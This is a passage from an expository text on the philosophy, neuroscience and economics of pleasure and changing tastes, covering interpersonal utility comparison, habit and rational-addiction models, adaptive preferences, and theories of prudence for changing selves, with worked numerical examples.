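Feldman gives the example of two people who get much the same taste from a beer, which one loves and the other hates. This may suggest that the same experience can please one person and displease another. Pallies and Dietz reply that the whole experience may differ even if the taste is the same, because the person who hates the beer probably also feels disgust. This reply also applies to Chase, and it makes the two theories hard to tell apart in practice. On both theories, a flavour can stay the same while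 the pleasure goes, but they differ on whether something else in the experience must change.

Some philosophers, such as Aydede (2014) in *How to Unify Theories of Sensory Pleasure*, try to combine the theories, and *An Honest Look at Hybrid Theories of Pleasure* examines such combinations. None of these theories supplies a unit for comparing Anna's pleasure with Ben's. If pleasure is an attitude, an observer can see how strongly Anna favours a curry by what she will give up for it. But this measures her attitude to curry only against her attitudes to other things, and all of her attitudes could be stronger than Ben's.

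### Same intensity, different pleasure

Cabanac's volunteers found sugar equally sweet whether they were hungry or full, but not equally pleasant, which is the kind of change Chase describes. Their reports are better evidence than his in one respect, because they compared tastes over about an hour rather than six years. Brain recordings suggest that ratings of sweetness and pleasantness depend partly on different areas.

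In the 1980s, Edmund Rolls and his colleagues recorded from single neurons in monkeys as they drank glucose until they wanted no more. Neurons in the primary taste cortex, the first part of the cortex to receive signals from the tongue, kept responding to glucose much as before. In the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, neurons that had responded to glucose stopped doing so as the monkeys became full, but still responded to other foods.

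Human brain scans show a similar but less clear division. Dana Small and colleagues (2003) gave people weak and strong versions of a pleasant sweet taste and an unpleasant bitter one. Activity in the amygdala and part of the insula varied with the strength of the taste, while activity in parts of the orbitofrontal cortex depended on whether it was pleasant. But Joel Winston and colleagues (2005) found that the amygdala's response to the intensity of a smell depended on how pleasant or unpleasant the smell was, so the amygdala doesn't seem to respond to intensity alone.

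Pleasantness can also change without any change in the body's needs. Hilke Plassmann and colleagues (2008) gave 20 people sips of wine in a brain scanner and told them the price of each. Some prices were false, so people tasted the same wine once priced at $10 a bottle and once at $90. They rated it as more pleasant at the higher price but no more intense, and activity rose in the medial orbitofrontal cortex but not in the primary taste areas. When they later tasted the wines without prices, the difference in pleasantness disappeared.

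These experiments make Chase's story more plausible because they show that liking can change while at least one sensory judgement stays the same. They don't prove that the flavour stayed the same in every way, since two tastes can be equally strong and still differ. Dennett could also point out that an intensity rating is itself a judgement. But his worry about distorted memories is weaker when the judgements are only minutes apart and the ratings of intensity and pleasantness don't change together.

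### Reading pleasure from a brain scan

If researchers could measure pleasure directly in the brain, they might not need ratings. Kragel, Treadway and colleagues (2023), in *A mesocorticolimbic signature of pleasure in the human brain*, tried to find a pattern of brain activity common to different pleasures. They combined data from 28 earlier studies, which had 494 participants in total. Ten studies used music, social scenes, pictures of food, erotic images or the prospect of money, and the other 18 involved pain, negative emotion or demanding mental tasks. They then used a statistical method to weight each small region of the scans so that the weighted pattern distinguished the pleasant states from the others.

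They tested this "signature" on four further studies. The results below use a measure that is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect discrimination. A value of 0.80 means that if someone picked one scan at random from each condition, the scan from the more pleasant condition would have the higher score 80 percent of the time.

| Comparison | People | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasant drink or neutral drink | 13 | 0.80 |
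| Choosing captions for cartoons, funny or merely descriptive | 24 | 0.82 |
| Cue for a $5 reward or for a $1 reward | 26 | 0.68 |
| News of winning or losing money | 26 | 0.68 |

The signature worked better for drinks and jokes than for money. Kragel and colleagues take this as evidence that it tracks pleasure rather than the value of a reward, especially because a different signature, trained on monetary wins and losses, distinguished the two at 0.85. But the drink test was small, and its result narrowly missed statistical significance.

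In another study, 19 people took naloxone, a drug that blocks opioid receptors, on one visit and a placebo on another. Naloxone reduced both the pleasure they reported from erotic images and the signature's response to the images. When they won money, it had no clear effect on their reported pleasure or the signature's response. These results fit the rat experiments in which opioid drugs changed liking, although the effects in people were only just statistically significant.

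A signature like this could help test whether Ben enjoys one dish more than another. It is much less useful for finding out whether he enjoys a dish more than Anna does. Kragel and colleagues scored each scan by its cosine similarity to the signature,

score = (w · x) / (|w| × |x|),

where w is the list of weights and x is the person's brain activity. If every part of Ben's response were three times as strong as Anna's, both the top and the bottom of the fraction would triple and his score would be the same as hers. Leaving out the division by |x| would keep the difference in strength, but the strength of a scanner's signal also varies with things like blood flow, so a stronger signal need not mean more pleasure.

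Researchers also need people's reports to know which brain states are pleasant. Dennett describes an imaginary machine that feeds one person's visual experience into another person's brain. The receiver reports a yellow sky, then a blue one after a technician turns the plug upside down. The only way to decide which orientation is correct is to check which one makes the two people's reports match, even though the machine was supposed to compare their experiences without relying on reports.

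Some philosophers go further and hold that it makes no sense to compare the qualities of two people's experiences. This is called the Frege-Schlick view, after Gottlob Frege and Moritz Schlick. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an experiment that makes such comparisons seem ordinary. Fifty people picked out the light that looked purely green to them, neither bluish nor yellowish, and their choices ranged from 490 to 520 nanometres, so it is natural to say that the same light looks green to one of them and bluish to another. A defender of the Frege-Schlick view could reply that each person is only comparing colours with other colours they see themselves. Similarly, when Anna ranks curry above stew and Ben ranks it below, each is only comparing their own experiences of the two dishes.

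### When "very strong" means different things

Even if people's experiences are comparable, their ratings may not be. The psychologist Linda Bartoshuk encountered this problem in her research on "supertasters", for whom bitter chemicals like PROP are extremely intense. When a supertaster calls a taste "very strong", she may mean something far more intense than another person does, because each is comparing it with the tastes they know. Bartoshuk likens this to the word "large", which refers to a different size when describing a mouse than when describing an elephant.

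Suppose we could measure sensations on a scale that is the same for everyone. Anna's strongest taste is 80 and Ben's is 40, and a certain coffee produces a taste of 48 in Anna and 32 in Ben. If each of them rates the coffee as a percentage of their own strongest taste, the results are

Anna: 48 / 80 = 60 percent,

Ben: 32 / 40 = 80 percent.

The coffee tastes stronger to Anna, but Ben gives it the higher rating. The same problem affects the sugar experiments. Likers and dislikers rated the strongest solution as about equally sweet, but this shows that it tasted equally sweet to both groups only if they meant the same thing by the top of the scale.

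Bartoshuk's remedy is to have people rate a taste against the strongest sensation of any kind that they can imagine, such as a terrible pain or a blinding light. She and her colleagues use a scale from 0 to 100, with "strong" at about 35, "very strong" at about 53 and the strongest imaginable sensation at 100. A similar scale for pleasure runs from the strongest imaginable dislike of any kind to the strongest imaginable liking. If Anna's and Ben's strongest sensations are both 100, they now rate the coffee 48 and 32, which is the right order.

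The remedy depends on people's strongest sensations being similarly intense. If Anna has had a kidney stone and her strongest sensation is 150, she will rate the coffee 48 / 150 = 32 percent, the same as Ben, and the difference between them won't show in their ratings. This matters less when researchers compare large groups, because differences in people's strongest sensations should mostly cancel out as long as supertasters have not suffered worse pains on average than other people. They don't cancel out when comparing only Anna and Ben.

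The way a person uses a rating scale can also change over time. The lottery winners in Brickman's study may have enjoyed breakfast as much as ever, and given it a low rating only because they now reserved the highest ratings for events like winning the lottery.

### Adding up two people's pleasure

Anna and Ben want to spend an evening together and will choose whichever event gives them more pleasure in total. Each rates a concert and a film from 0 to 10.

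| | Concert | Film |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | 9 | 5 |
| Ben | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 11 | 9 |
| Total if Ben's points are worth three of Anna's | 9 + 6 = 15 | 5 + 12 = 17 |

The concert wins if one of Ben's points stands for as much pleasure as one of Anna's, but the film wins if it stands for three times as much. More generally, if one of Ben's points is worth k of Anna's, the film wins when

5 + 4k > 9 + 2k,

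which is true whenever k is greater than 2. Adding ten points to all of Ben's ratings would make no difference, as both totals would rise equally. So they don't need to know whether Ben is happier than Anna overall, only how the size of his points compares with the size of hers. (They would need to know who is happier if they wanted to give priority to the person who is worse off.)

The British economist Lionel Robbins argued in 1932 that there is no scientific way to compare one person's satisfaction with another's. We can observe what other people choose and hear what they say, but we can't observe how much satisfaction they get. Robbins remarked that testing people's blood would measure their blood, not their satisfaction, and he might well have said the same about brain scans. In 1938 he retold a story about an official in India who explained Bentham's ideas to a high-caste Brahmin. The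 Brahmin replied that he was ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable. Robbins had no sympathy with this claim, but he did not think science could refute it. In his view, treating people as equally capable of satisfaction was an ethical assumption.

The main objection to Robbins is that his doubt covers too much. If no evidence counts, we can't even say that a man screaming with burns is suffering more than a woman with a slight itch. Few people would accept that, and Robbins himself agreed that people make such comparisons in everyday life. We also have much better evidence for comparing the burns with the itch than for comparing Anna and Ben's evening out.

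John Harsanyi replied in 1955 that people compare satisfactions by assuming that human minds are basically alike. If two people have similar bodies, upbringings and characters, and behave in the same way, he thought it would be unscientific to suppose that one of them feels ten times as much satisfaction as the other. When people do differ, we can look for the causes and allow for them. Harsanyi described a single function V(x, R), where x is an outcome and R is everything about a person that affects how much it satisfies them. In this model, Anna and Ben enjoy the concert differently because they have different values of R.

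The difficulty is that people's choices don't fix this function completely. Because the unit of each person's utility is arbitrary, we could replace V with

k(R) × V(x, R),

where k(R) is any positive number that depends on what the person is like, and everyone's choices would stay the same. Harsanyi's principle requires two people with the same R to have the same k. It gives no value of k for people who differ, and Anna and Ben differ in their genes, their upbringing and probably their moods. Psychologists would have to discover how k depends on such things, but to do this by comparing different people they would already need to know who feels more.

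Drugs may offer a partial way to compare pleasure between people. Naloxone blocks a person's opioid receptors for an hour or two, so the same person can rate pleasures with and without it. If Anna enjoys things less on the drug, that is some reason to think that someone whose opioid system is always less active also enjoys things less than Anna normally does. This inference assumes that a lasting difference between people has the same effect as a brief change in one person, which may be false because a brain can adapt to long-term low opioid activity.

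Another approach gives everyone the same range by setting each person's worst option at 0 and their best at 1. This prevents anyone from gaining influence by using bigger numbers or claiming stronger feelings. The philosopher Daniel Hausman argued in 1995 that this is the only defensible way to compare how well people's preferences are satisfied. But he also thought its results were ethically unattractive, and took this as a reason not to equate wellbeing with getting what one prefers.

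With only two events, the rule gives a tie, because each event is one person's best and the other's worst. Adding a third event can break the tie even if neither person would choose it. If they add a poetry reading that Anna rates 1 and Ben rates 2, Anna's ratings run from 1 to 9, which puts the film halfway up her range at 0.5. The film then beats the concert by 1.5 to 1. If they instead add a boxing match that Anna rates 5 and Ben rates 0, the concert moves halfway up Ben's range and wins by 1.5 to 1. The result changes even though the concert and the film have not. Basing each person's range on every possible experience, rather than on the listed events, would avoid this problem, but nobody can rate them all.

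The same range can also hide a real difference in how much people enjoy things. A person with severe anhedonia may get only faint pleasure from their favourite activity, but the rule scores it 1, the same as Anna's greatest pleasure. The range can hide changes within one person's life too. In the table of utilities for curry, stew and rice, Ben's numbers run from 0 to 1 at both 25 and 35. If he had been depressed at 25 and hardly enjoyed any of the three dishes, his numbers could have been the same.

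## Can one utility function describe a person whose tastes change?

Ben ranked rice above curry at 25 and curry above rice at 35, so no single ranking of dishes fits him at both ages. Some economists keep one utility function and attribute the change to something else about the person, such as skill or habit. Others accept that the ranking changes and ask whether the changes follow a more general ranking.

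### A fixed taste for music

In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, Stigler and Becker (1977) proposed that economists treat tastes as stable over a lifetime and much the same in everyone. They compared tastes to the Rocky Mountains, which are the same for all visitors and will still be there next year. They argued that when people behave differently, economists should look for differences in prices and incomes, including hidden ones, rather than settle for saying that tastes differ.

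Music is their main example, because people often come to want more of it the more they hear. In their model, people don't want concerts or records for their own sake. They want the appreciation of music, which they produce from their time and their skill as listeners:

U = U(M, Z),

M = M(t, S),

S today = h(M in earlier periods, E).

Here M is the amount of appreciation, Z is everything else the person consumes, t is the time spent on music, S is skill, and E is education and similar advantages. Past appreciation adds to today's skill, and skill increases the appreciation produced by each hour of listening, while the utility function U stays the same.

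Suppose, with invented numbers, that M = t × S and that an hour of Anna's time is worth $20. As a beginner she has S = 1, so a unit of appreciation takes an hour and costs her $20. After years of listening she has S = 2, and a unit costs $10. She consumes more appreciation because it has become cheaper, just as she might buy more cheese after its price fell. Her early listening was also partly an investment, which Stigler and Becker subtract from its cost:

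price of a unit of M = (value of an hour) / (extra M from another hour) − A,

where A is the value of the time that her added skill will save her later. If A is $4 when she starts, the true price of her first unit is $16.

Anna won't necessarily spend more hours on music as she gets better at it. If her skill doubles and she goes from 10 units of appreciation to 15, her listening time falls from 10 hours to 7.5. If she goes to 30 units, it rises to 15 hours. Each unit now takes half as long, so her listening time grows only if she more than doubles her appreciation.

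Stigler and Becker explain heroin use by assuming that the user wants euphoria and that each use makes later euphoria harder to produce, not easier. Suppose S, the euphoria produced by each dose, falls from 1 to 0.5, and the user cuts back from 10 units of euphoria a week to 8. That now takes 16 doses instead of 10, so heroin use rises while the pleasure from it falls. In Robinson and Berridge's theory of addiction, use rises because the user comes to want the drug more. Their theory can also explain why drug cues set off cravings, whereas it is hard to see how a cue would change the number of doses needed to produce a given amount of euphoria.

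### Skill or taste?

With M = t × S, the utility function in the music example is U(t × S, Z). An observer who sees only Anna's hours and her other spending could call S her skill and conclude that her taste is fixed, or call S the strength of her taste for music and conclude that it has doubled. Both descriptions predict the same choices.

*Accounting for Changing Tastes* (Jacobs, 2016) traces this objection to Tyler Cowen, who argued in 1989 that assuming a change in someone's ability to relax to music may be as arbitrary as assuming a change in taste. Joel Sobel added in 2005 that the economist can freely choose how much skill people have, how it grows and what they produce with it. With that much freedom, the model can fit any behaviour. The function u(x, s) has the same weakness if a researcher can add new states after seeing the choices.

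Stigler and Becker admitted that nobody could prove their thesis directly, and asked readers to judge it by how useful it was. It predicts, for example, that a price rise will reduce addicts' use of heroin only slightly, but will reduce listening a good deal among people whose love of music has grown with practice. To test the central claim, though, researchers would have to measure S separately from the behaviour it is supposed to explain.

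The evidence on musical pleasure weighs against the idea that S is skill in the ordinary sense. People with musical anhedonia don't lack such skill, and musical perception accounted for little of the genetic variation in enjoyment among the Swedish twins. A defender could reply that S includes the connection between a person's auditory and reward systems, but then having more S is almost the same as having a stronger taste.

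### Getting used to more

Habit models also keep one function, but in them past consumption directly affects present pleasure. In a simple version, pleasure is c − h, where c is what a person consumes and h is what the person is used to. The next period's h is the average of this period's h and c. Suppose Anna has always had 10 units of some comfort, and her supply then rises permanently to 14.

| Period | Consumption c | Habit h | Pleasure c − h |
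|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rise | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| First | 14 | 10 | 4 |
| Second | 14 | 12 | 2 |
| Third | 14 | 13 | 1 |
| Fourth | 14 | 13.5 | 0.5 |

The extra pleasure halves each period, so it adds up to only 4 + 2 + 1 + 0.5 + … = 8, even if Anna keeps the higher level of consumption forever. To keep her pleasure at 4, she would have to raise her consumption by another 2 units every period.

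Losing the extra comfort takes away as much pleasure as gaining it added. If Anna drops back to 10 after one period, her habit stands at 12, and her pleasure is −2, then −1, then −0.5 and so on. These values add up to −4, which cancels the gain. The gain is cancelled however long the rise lasts, so in this model a temporary luxury brings no net pleasure.

That is probably too pessimistic as a general rule. The Swedish winners of large lottery prizes were still more satisfied with their lives many years later. A weaker habit would allow for this. If pleasure is c − h/2, Anna's pleasure goes from 5 to 9 when her consumption rises, then falls towards 7, so she keeps half the gain.

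Jacobs reviews a good deal of evidence that past spending affects present spending. In 1966, Houthakker and Taylor found habit effects in American data for most of the goods they studied, although for some goods, buying more in the recent past went with buying less now. Several studies that followed individual households also found habit effects, but others found none.

Economists also disagree about whether people foresee their habits. Robert Pollak assumed in 1970 that they don't, but many economists have since built models in which they do. Laboratory experiments can test this, because the experimenter uses payments to set how habits form and knows the best plan. Fehr and Zych (1998) found that participants consumed too much early on and didn't learn to stop, even after extensive training. In a more complicated experiment by Brown, Chua and Camerer (2009), participants came close to the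 best plan after a few rounds. Those who had seen an example of a successful plan did well from the start.

### Rational addiction

In 1988 Becker and Kevin Murphy applied the idea of foreseen habits to addiction. In their theory of rational addiction, a person knows how using a drug today will affect their later life and uses it only if the whole plan still seems worthwhile.

The key condition is that past use raises the value of present use. The simple habit model doesn't meet it, because in c − h another unit of consumption adds one unit of pleasure whatever the person is used to. The following invented numbers, which show how good a day is for Carla, do meet the condition.

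| | Doesn't smoke today | Smokes today | Gain from smoking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has never smoked | 10 | 12 | 2 |
| Has smoked before | 2 | 7 | 5 |

Past smoking makes Carla's day worse whether she smokes or not, but it raises what she gains from a cigarette from 2 to 5. (In the full model, this effect must also outweigh any increase in the future harm from further use.)

Suppose she has never smoked and has only two days to plan. Smoking on both days gives 12 + 7 = 19, while waiting until the second day gives 10 + 12 = 22, so it is better to wait. But if she gives tomorrow only a fraction d of the weight she gives today, she starts at once when

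12 + 7d > 10 + 12d,

which is true if d is below 0.4. Once she has started, she smokes on the second day as well, because 7 is more than 2. In this model, addicts are people who care little about the future, and they are following a consistent plan.

If people plan like this, news about the future should affect what they do now. A smoker who expects a large tax rise next year has a reason to start cutting down this year. Becker and his co-authors built a test on this idea in the early 1990s. In a simplified form, it estimates

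use this year = a × use last year + b × use next year − p × price + other influences.

A positive a suggests a habit, and a positive b suggests that people look ahead.

Auld and Grootendorst (2004) showed that the test can also make milk, eggs and oranges look rationally addictive. In simulations, they found that this is likely when consumption changes slowly from year to year, or when demand causes even a small part of the variation in prices.

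The first problem is easy to reproduce. Suppose people never plan ahead, and each year's departure from average milk consumption is 0.9 times last year's plus a random shock. If we leave prices out and estimate one year's departure from the years on either side, the best weight for each neighbouring year is

0.9 / (1 + 0.9²) ≈ 0.50.

Next year's consumption can seem to matter as much as last year's simply because neighbouring years are alike. Dragone and Raggi call this the milk addiction paradox, and say it seems more likely in data that combine many people's consumption.

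So a positive result for cigarettes is weak evidence that smokers planned their addiction. Becker and Murphy also pointed out that smoking declined in the United States after its health risks became widely known. This shows that many smokers respond to information about the future, but people can do that without a lifelong plan.

Some of what addicts do is hard to explain with the theory of rational addiction. *Addiction, Cognition, and the Visceral Brain* lists evidence that drug users respond to prices and information, but also evidence that they check into rehabilitation centres or take disulfiram, a medicine that makes them feel ill if they drink alcohol. Yuengert argues that the theory can't explain why people would restrict their own options like this.

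When critics pointed to unhappy addicts, Becker replied that people start taking a drug without knowing how strongly it will affect them. Someone can take a reasonable risk and regret the result, as a careful investor can lose money. This explains regret better than it explains why some people take disulfiram, a drug that makes drinking alcohol unpleasant. A person who expects to keep to a plan not to drink gains nothing by taking it.

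### The potential addict

People have a reason to restrict their options if they expect to disagree with themselves later. The economist Peter Hammond gave a simple example in 1976, which he called the potential addict. Suppose Carla is curious about a drug. Before she has tried it, she gives the three possible outcomes these utilities:

- try it and stop: 3
- never try it: 2
- become addicted: 0.

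Trying the drug changes her taste, and afterwards she rates carrying on at 2 and stopping at 1. The outcome she likes best at the start requires her to stop after trying it, which by then she will no longer want to do. What happens next depends on whether she foresees this and whether she can do anything about it.

| How Carla chooses | What she does | Utility by her first ranking |
|---|---|---|
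| Naively | Plans to try it and stop, but carries on | 0 |
| With foresight (economists call this sophisticated choice) | Sees that she would carry on, so never starts | 2 |
| With commitment | Arranges things so that she has to stop, then tries it | 3 |

With foresight, Carla works backwards. She first asks what she would do after trying the drug, and sees that she would carry on. Trying it would therefore lead to addiction, which she likes less than never trying it. She gives up her favourite outcome, trying the drug and then stopping, because she can't trust herself to stop.

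A reliable way to commit herself in advance would raise her utility from 2 to 3, so she would give up any amount of utility less than 1 to get it. Someone whose ranking never changed would give up nothing, because removing an option can't help a person who would choose the best one anyway.

Carla tries the drug only if she can bind herself to stop afterward. An observer who thought that all three outcomes were open to her in both cases would wrongly conclude that she had reversed her preference between trying and abstaining. To predict her choices, the observer needs to know how she ranks the outcomes before and after trying the drug, and to have some idea of how well she foresees the change.

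Many people probably fall between naivety and full foresight. Loewenstein and colleagues' formula for projection bias can describe them, if we assume that Carla's numbers before and after trying the drug are on the same scale. Carrying on would really be worth 2 − 1 = 1 more to her than stopping once she has tried the drug, but at present it seems worth 0 − 3 = −3. She predicts

(1 − a) × 1 + a × (−3) = 1 − 4a.

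If a is above 0.25, the prediction is negative, so she expects to stop. She then tries the drug and keeps taking it, even though she knew her taste would shift in that direction.

Changing tastes don't always cause this kind of conflict. If Carla liked the drug more after trying it but still preferred to stop, she would try it and stop whether or not she foresaw the change, and her first ranking would predict everything she did. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* (Selden and Wei, 2015) gives conditions, in a setting with a single good, under which naive and sophisticated people make the same plan and never revise it. A utility function with unchanging tastes can then represent that plan.

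### Steps that never lead back

Carl Christian von Weizsäcker (2013), in *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences*, asks whether one ranking can exist when tastes really change. His answer depends on the direction of the change. He calls a person's preferences adaptive if, whenever they prefer y to x while used to x, they still prefer y after getting used to y. For example, someone who lives in Berlin but would rather live in Paris must still prefer Paris after moving there.

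A person with adaptive preferences can still rank the same options differently at different times. Someone might prefer Berlin while living in Berlin and Paris while living in Paris, so that neither move ever seems worthwhile. Von Weizsäcker therefore looks at what a person can reach through a series of steps, each an improvement by the person's tastes at the time. If such steps could lead back to the starting point, it would make little sense to call them progress.

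He works through an example with two goods, which becomes quite simple with convenient numbers. Suppose Anna is used to c curries and s stews a year. She accepts a change to c′ curries and s′ stews whenever

c / c′ + s / s′ < 2.

She starts with 20 of each. If someone offers her 80 curries and 10 stews, the sum is 20/80 + 20/10 = 2.25, so she refuses. If they offer 40 curries and 14 stews, the sum is 20/40 + 20/14, or about 1.93, so she accepts. Once she is used to 40 curries and 14 stews, the sum for the offer of 80 and 10 becomes 40/80 + 14/10 = 1.9, so she accepts that too.

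| | Curries c | Stews s | c × s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20 | 20 | 400 |
| After the first change | 40 | 14 | 560 |
| After the second change | 80 | 10 | 800 |

The product c × s rises with every change she accepts. This is no accident, because two positive numbers that add up to less than 2 always have a product below 1. If c/c′ and s/s′ add up to less than 2, then

(c × s) / (c′ × s′) < 1,

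so c′ × s′ is greater than c × s. Since the product can only go up, Anna can never return to 20 and 20 through changes that she welcomes at the time. The product works as a single ranking behind her changing tastes.

There is a similar argument for any number of goods. Write u(x | y) for how good x is for someone used to y, and suppose that getting used to a thing never makes it worse, so that u(x | x) is at least as high as u(x | y). If a person moves from x to y and then from y to z, each time to something better, then

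u(x | x) < u(y | x) ≤ u(y | y) < u(z | y) ≤ u(z | z).

Each step raises the value of what the person has, as judged by the tastes that go with having it, so the steps can't lead back to an earlier point.

This short proof compares how good things are under different tastes, which Chase and Sanborn couldn't do with their coffee. Von Weizsäcker's main theorem avoids that comparison by using only rankings, but it needs other conditions. Tastes must change smoothly with what the person consumes, and more of everything must always be better. With two goods, a curve joining equally good combinations under one taste can meet such a curve under another taste at most once, unless the two curves are identical. With more goods, he adds a condition that lets the person replace a roundabout step with a more direct one.

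Under these conditions, adaptive preferences rule out circles in a model where tastes adjust fully after one period. In the other direction, he proves that a single ranking exists if there are no circles and what a person ends up buying on a given budget doesn't depend on their starting tastes. In this ranking, one combination is above another exactly when a series of improvements leads from the second to the first.

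Adaptive preferences alone aren't enough. Suppose Ben's rankings of three dishes depend as follows on which one he usually eats.

| Ben is used to | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curry | Stew | Curry | Rice |
| Stew | Rice | Stew | Curry |
| Rice | Curry | Rice | Stew |

Each time Ben switches to his first choice, he still prefers it to the dish he gave up, so his preferences are adaptive. Yet he goes from curry to stew to rice and back to curry. The smoothness conditions don't apply here, because with three separate dishes he can't make small changes in quantity.

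Some people's tastes move the other way. In *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences*, von Weizsäcker (2005) calls preferences "anti-adaptive" when getting used to something makes it less attractive compared with the alternatives. Imagine someone who wants coffee whenever she has tea and tea whenever she has coffee. Each swap is an improvement when she makes it, but after two swaps she is back where she began. If she paid ten cents for each swap, she would lose money like the stamp collector with circular preferences, even though her ranking at any one moment is consistent.

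No ranking of tea and coffee alone can describe someone who prefers tea after coffee and coffee after tea, because it would have to put each above the other. A utility function can describe her if it depends on both the drink she is offered and the drink she has just had. Much of sensory-specific satiety looks like this. Von Weizsäcker argues that a liking for variety does not threaten his theory if we count consumption over a long enough period, such as all the meat and fish someone eats in a month. That works for a person who alternates between the two, but less well if people can tire of a food for months, as the evidence from the Ethiopian refugee camp suggests.

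Even where the single ranking exists, it doesn't measure pleasure. In Anna's case it shows which combinations she can reach by steps she accepts, and these can include ones she would have refused at the start. If c is the number of whiskies she drinks in a month and s is the number of evenings she spends with friends, then by the same arithmetic, 80 whiskies and 10 evenings rank above 20 of each.

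Jacobs reports that Pollak objected to judging people by such a long-run ranking, because people who don't foresee how their tastes will change can't make the judgement themselves. Anna turns down the 80 whiskies at the start but accepts them after the middle step. Anyone who uses the product c × s to judge favours her later choice over her earlier one.

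## Which of a person's changing preferences should count?

Once Anna was used to each new mix of curry and stew, she liked it better than the one she had given up. Other choices have the opposite effect. Suppose Carla is deciding whether to marry, and whichever life she chooses, she will then prefer the other. The case comes from *Prudence for Changing Selves* (Bykvist, 2006). The numbers below, which show how much she would favour each life, are invented.

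| | Married life | Single life |
|---|---|---|
| Carla if she marries | 4 | 6 |
| Carla if she stays single | 3 | 2 |

Suppose a woman is deciding whether to marry, and she will later prefer whichever life she didn't choose. The rule "Do what you will prefer" gives her no answer, because it implies that she shouldn't marry if she is going to marry, and that she should if she is going to stay single.

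The rule can also approve of both options. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2018), a woman called Deborah has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, she will have a different child without that risk. She now thinks it much better to wait. But she would love whichever child she had and wouldn't exchange that child for the other, so she would be glad of either choice.

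Being glad of a choice afterwards is therefore weak evidence that it was right. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed that governments may nudge people towards an option if those people would judge that it made them better off. In *Nudging for changing selves*, Pettigrew (2022) discusses the worry that people sometimes approve of a nudge only because it has changed their values.

### What a person wants now

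The simplest answer is that only Carla's present preferences count. The philosopher Yoaav Isaacs defended this view in 2020. If rational choice means finding the best way to get what one wants, it makes little sense to pursue aims one has given up or doesn't have yet. And if Carla cares now about what she will want later, her present preferences already reflect her future ones, so adding the future ones separately would count them twice.

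Counting only present preferences causes difficulty when a person cares too little, or not at all, about her future ones. Pettigrew describes Fernando, who can sign a binding agreement to give a tenth of his pension to charity. He wants to do this now, but he knows that when he retires he will want his children to have the money. On this view, he should sign, then undo the agreement when he retires if he can, since his preferences at that time will be the present ones. The view always favours the preferences he has when he chooses, even if he has to live with the result after they change.

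Many apparent conflicts of this kind are not real. In *Prudence*, Bricker (1980) imagines a diner who wants dessert after dinner but will be too full to enjoy it. If he wants it only on condition that he still wants it when it comes, he already prefers to go without dessert if he is full, so he agrees with his later self. Most desires for food are probably like this. At 25 Ben hated curry, but he had no objection to eating it at 35 if he liked it by then. Real conflicts are more likely over things people want whether or not they go on wanting them, such as giving to charity or finishing a book.

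### What a person used to want

The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote that when he was young he wanted above all to be a poet, even if he later stopped wanting to be one. He later lost the desire. Did he still have a reason to write poems? Richard Brandt thought it would be strange to base a decision partly on what you wanted ten years ago.

Bricker thinks past desires can count. His example is a man who has devoted his life to writing a masterpiece that will make him famous after his death. He finishes it, falls fatally ill, and in his last moments stops caring about fame. He can send the manuscript to a publisher or leave it where nobody will find it. If someone had asked him in his youth whether a changed, dying self should decide, he would have said no. Bricker thinks the man should take those earlier wishes into account.

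His proposal is to score a whole life by how much the person favours it at each moment, averaged over that life. He uses an average because a sum can give the wrong answer. Suppose a man of 50 can die now or live one more year in severe decline. Throughout his life he has rated the shorter life at 101 and the longer one at 100. With one rating a year, the longer life has the higher total,

51 × 100 = 5,100 against 50 × 101 = 5,050,

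although he never once preferred it. The averages, 100 and 101, give the right order.

Bricker then judges each possible life by the preferences the person would have while living it. A person can prefer the life they end up with and still have had a better option. Bricker imagines a pill that makes someone a miserable slave who always prefers what happens to what might have happened. The slave might rate his life at −10 and every alternative at −20. He would still have done better to refuse the pill and have a life that he would have rated above zero while living it.

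If the numbers in Carla's table are averages over each life, this method compares the 4 she would give her married life with the 2 she would give her single life, so she should marry. Bykvist likewise holds that how she would have felt about a life she never leads is irrelevant.

Comparing the ratings Carla would give each life while living it can overrule a preference she would have either way. Suppose that if she married, she would rate marriage at −2 and single life at −5, and that if she stayed single, she would rate marriage at 9 and single life at 7. She would prefer marriage in both cases, but by this comparison she should stay single, because she would rate single life at 7 while living it and marriage at only −2. That seems right if the numbers measure how well each life suits her. It also assumes that the 7 she would give if single represents a better life than the −2 she would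 give if married, which neither her choices nor her ratings can fully establish.

### Which part of a life went better?

The same problem arises within one life. The philosopher Thomas Nagel described someone who prefers an adventurous life to a quiet one when young, and the reverse when old. Moreno (2025), in *Diachronic or Counterfactual?*, assigns these numbers to the case.

| | Adventurous youth | Quiet old age |
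|---|---|---|
| Attitude when young | 10 | −5 |
| Attitude when old | −3 | 7 |

On a time-relative view of well-being, a person's youth can be better than their old age from the standpoint of youth, but worse from the standpoint of old age. Bykvist (2022), in *Wellbeing and Changing Attitudes Across Time*, objects that we could then never say whether someone's life had improved. He would instead compare periods by how much the person favours each one while living through it. He thinks a period can't be good for someone at the time if they are indifferent to it then.

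Moreno replies that a young person who hates the thought of a quiet old age may be worse off for knowing that it is coming. In her view, how well off someone is at a time depends on all their attitudes at that time, which gives 10 − 5 = 5 for youth and −3 + 7 = 4 for old age. She distinguishes this from how good a period is for them, which depends on every attitude they ever have to it and comes to 10 − 3 = 7 for youth and −5 + 7 = 2 for old age.

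She allows that Bykvist's method works when people don't really care about the other period. A young man who loves grapes may say he would like grapes in old age, but he probably means only that he would enjoy some now. For pleasures like these, we can reasonably judge each period by the tastes the person has then. The disagreement matters more in the case of the young adventurer who despises the person she will become.

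### Giving each self a weight

Pettigrew treats a person as a group of past, present and future selves, whose utilities should go into a weighted average. In his main example, Aneri can become a police officer or a conservation officer. With her current values, she would find police work frustrating because it would give her little room to do things her own way. But people's values often shift to suit their jobs, so she expects police training to make her value conformity more.

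| | Police | Conservation |
|---|---|---|
| Past Aneri | 3 | 5 |
| Present Aneri | 3 | 5 |
| Future Aneri, in that job | 10 | 5 |

Suppose her past gets no weight, her present gets w and her future gets 1 − w. The police job wins if

3w + 10(1 − w) > 5,

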